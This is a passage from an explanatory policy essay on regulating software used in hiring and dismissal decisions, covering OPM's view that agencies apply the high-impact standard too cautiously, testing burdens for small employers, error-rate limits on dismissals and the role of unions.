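Federal hiring takes 87 days on average. In *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM argues that agencies have read the high-impact standard too cautiously, holding back AI that could help. OPM bases this on conversations with agencies, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of hiring times with and without AI. But it is plausible that officials who are unsure whether a rule covers them will avoid the software altogether, even where it would help.

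Testing takes more work for small employers relative to their size. The invented employer could have assessors spend five hours on each of 500 employees, or 2,500 hours, which is manageable for a company with 10,000 staff. A company with 50 staff would need only 250 hours to assess everyone, but about two of them would be below standard, far too few to estimate the program's error rate. It would have to rely on the vendor's results from other companies, which might not apply. A sensible rule for small employers might forbid using such a program for dismissals unless the vendor had tested it in similar workplaces.

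Specific rules also go out of date. OMB's memorandum replaced one that was only a year old, though Anex-Ries notes that it kept many of the same practices. Barrett and colleagues left detailed guidance on AI agents to a future version of their profile. Duties tied to decisions seem to last longer. Lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and because the duty is tied to the refusal, it also covers models invented since then.

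More guidance also means more to read. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, analysed more than 7,700 recommendations from 52 documents on AI, cybersecurity, privacy and risk, according to GovWhitePapers' summary of its report. The researchers combined them into 258 practices, about one for every 30 recommendations. An employer following several documents may therefore repeat much of the same work. A new profile for dismissals would be most useful if it replaced some of that reading.

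The hardest problem is deciding who would set a limit on errors. Suppose a regulator required at least 90% of dismissals made with the help of software to be correct. The invented employer could not dismiss everyone flagged, since only 40% of the flags are correct, but it could keep using its assessors, whose decisions are correct about 92% of the time. Another employer might only appear to reach 90% if its assessors relied on the same misleading customer ratings as the program. The regulator would therefore also have to specify how employers determine whether a dismissal was correct, and the method would differ between a warehouse and a hospital.

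Employers know those differences best but bear little of the harm from a wrongful dismissal. A collective agreement could give staff a say by letting a union and an employer negotiate the standard of work and the acceptable error rate for one workplace. In the United States, though, only about 6% of private-sector employees belong to a union, so most would still depend on their employer or a legislature to set the limit.
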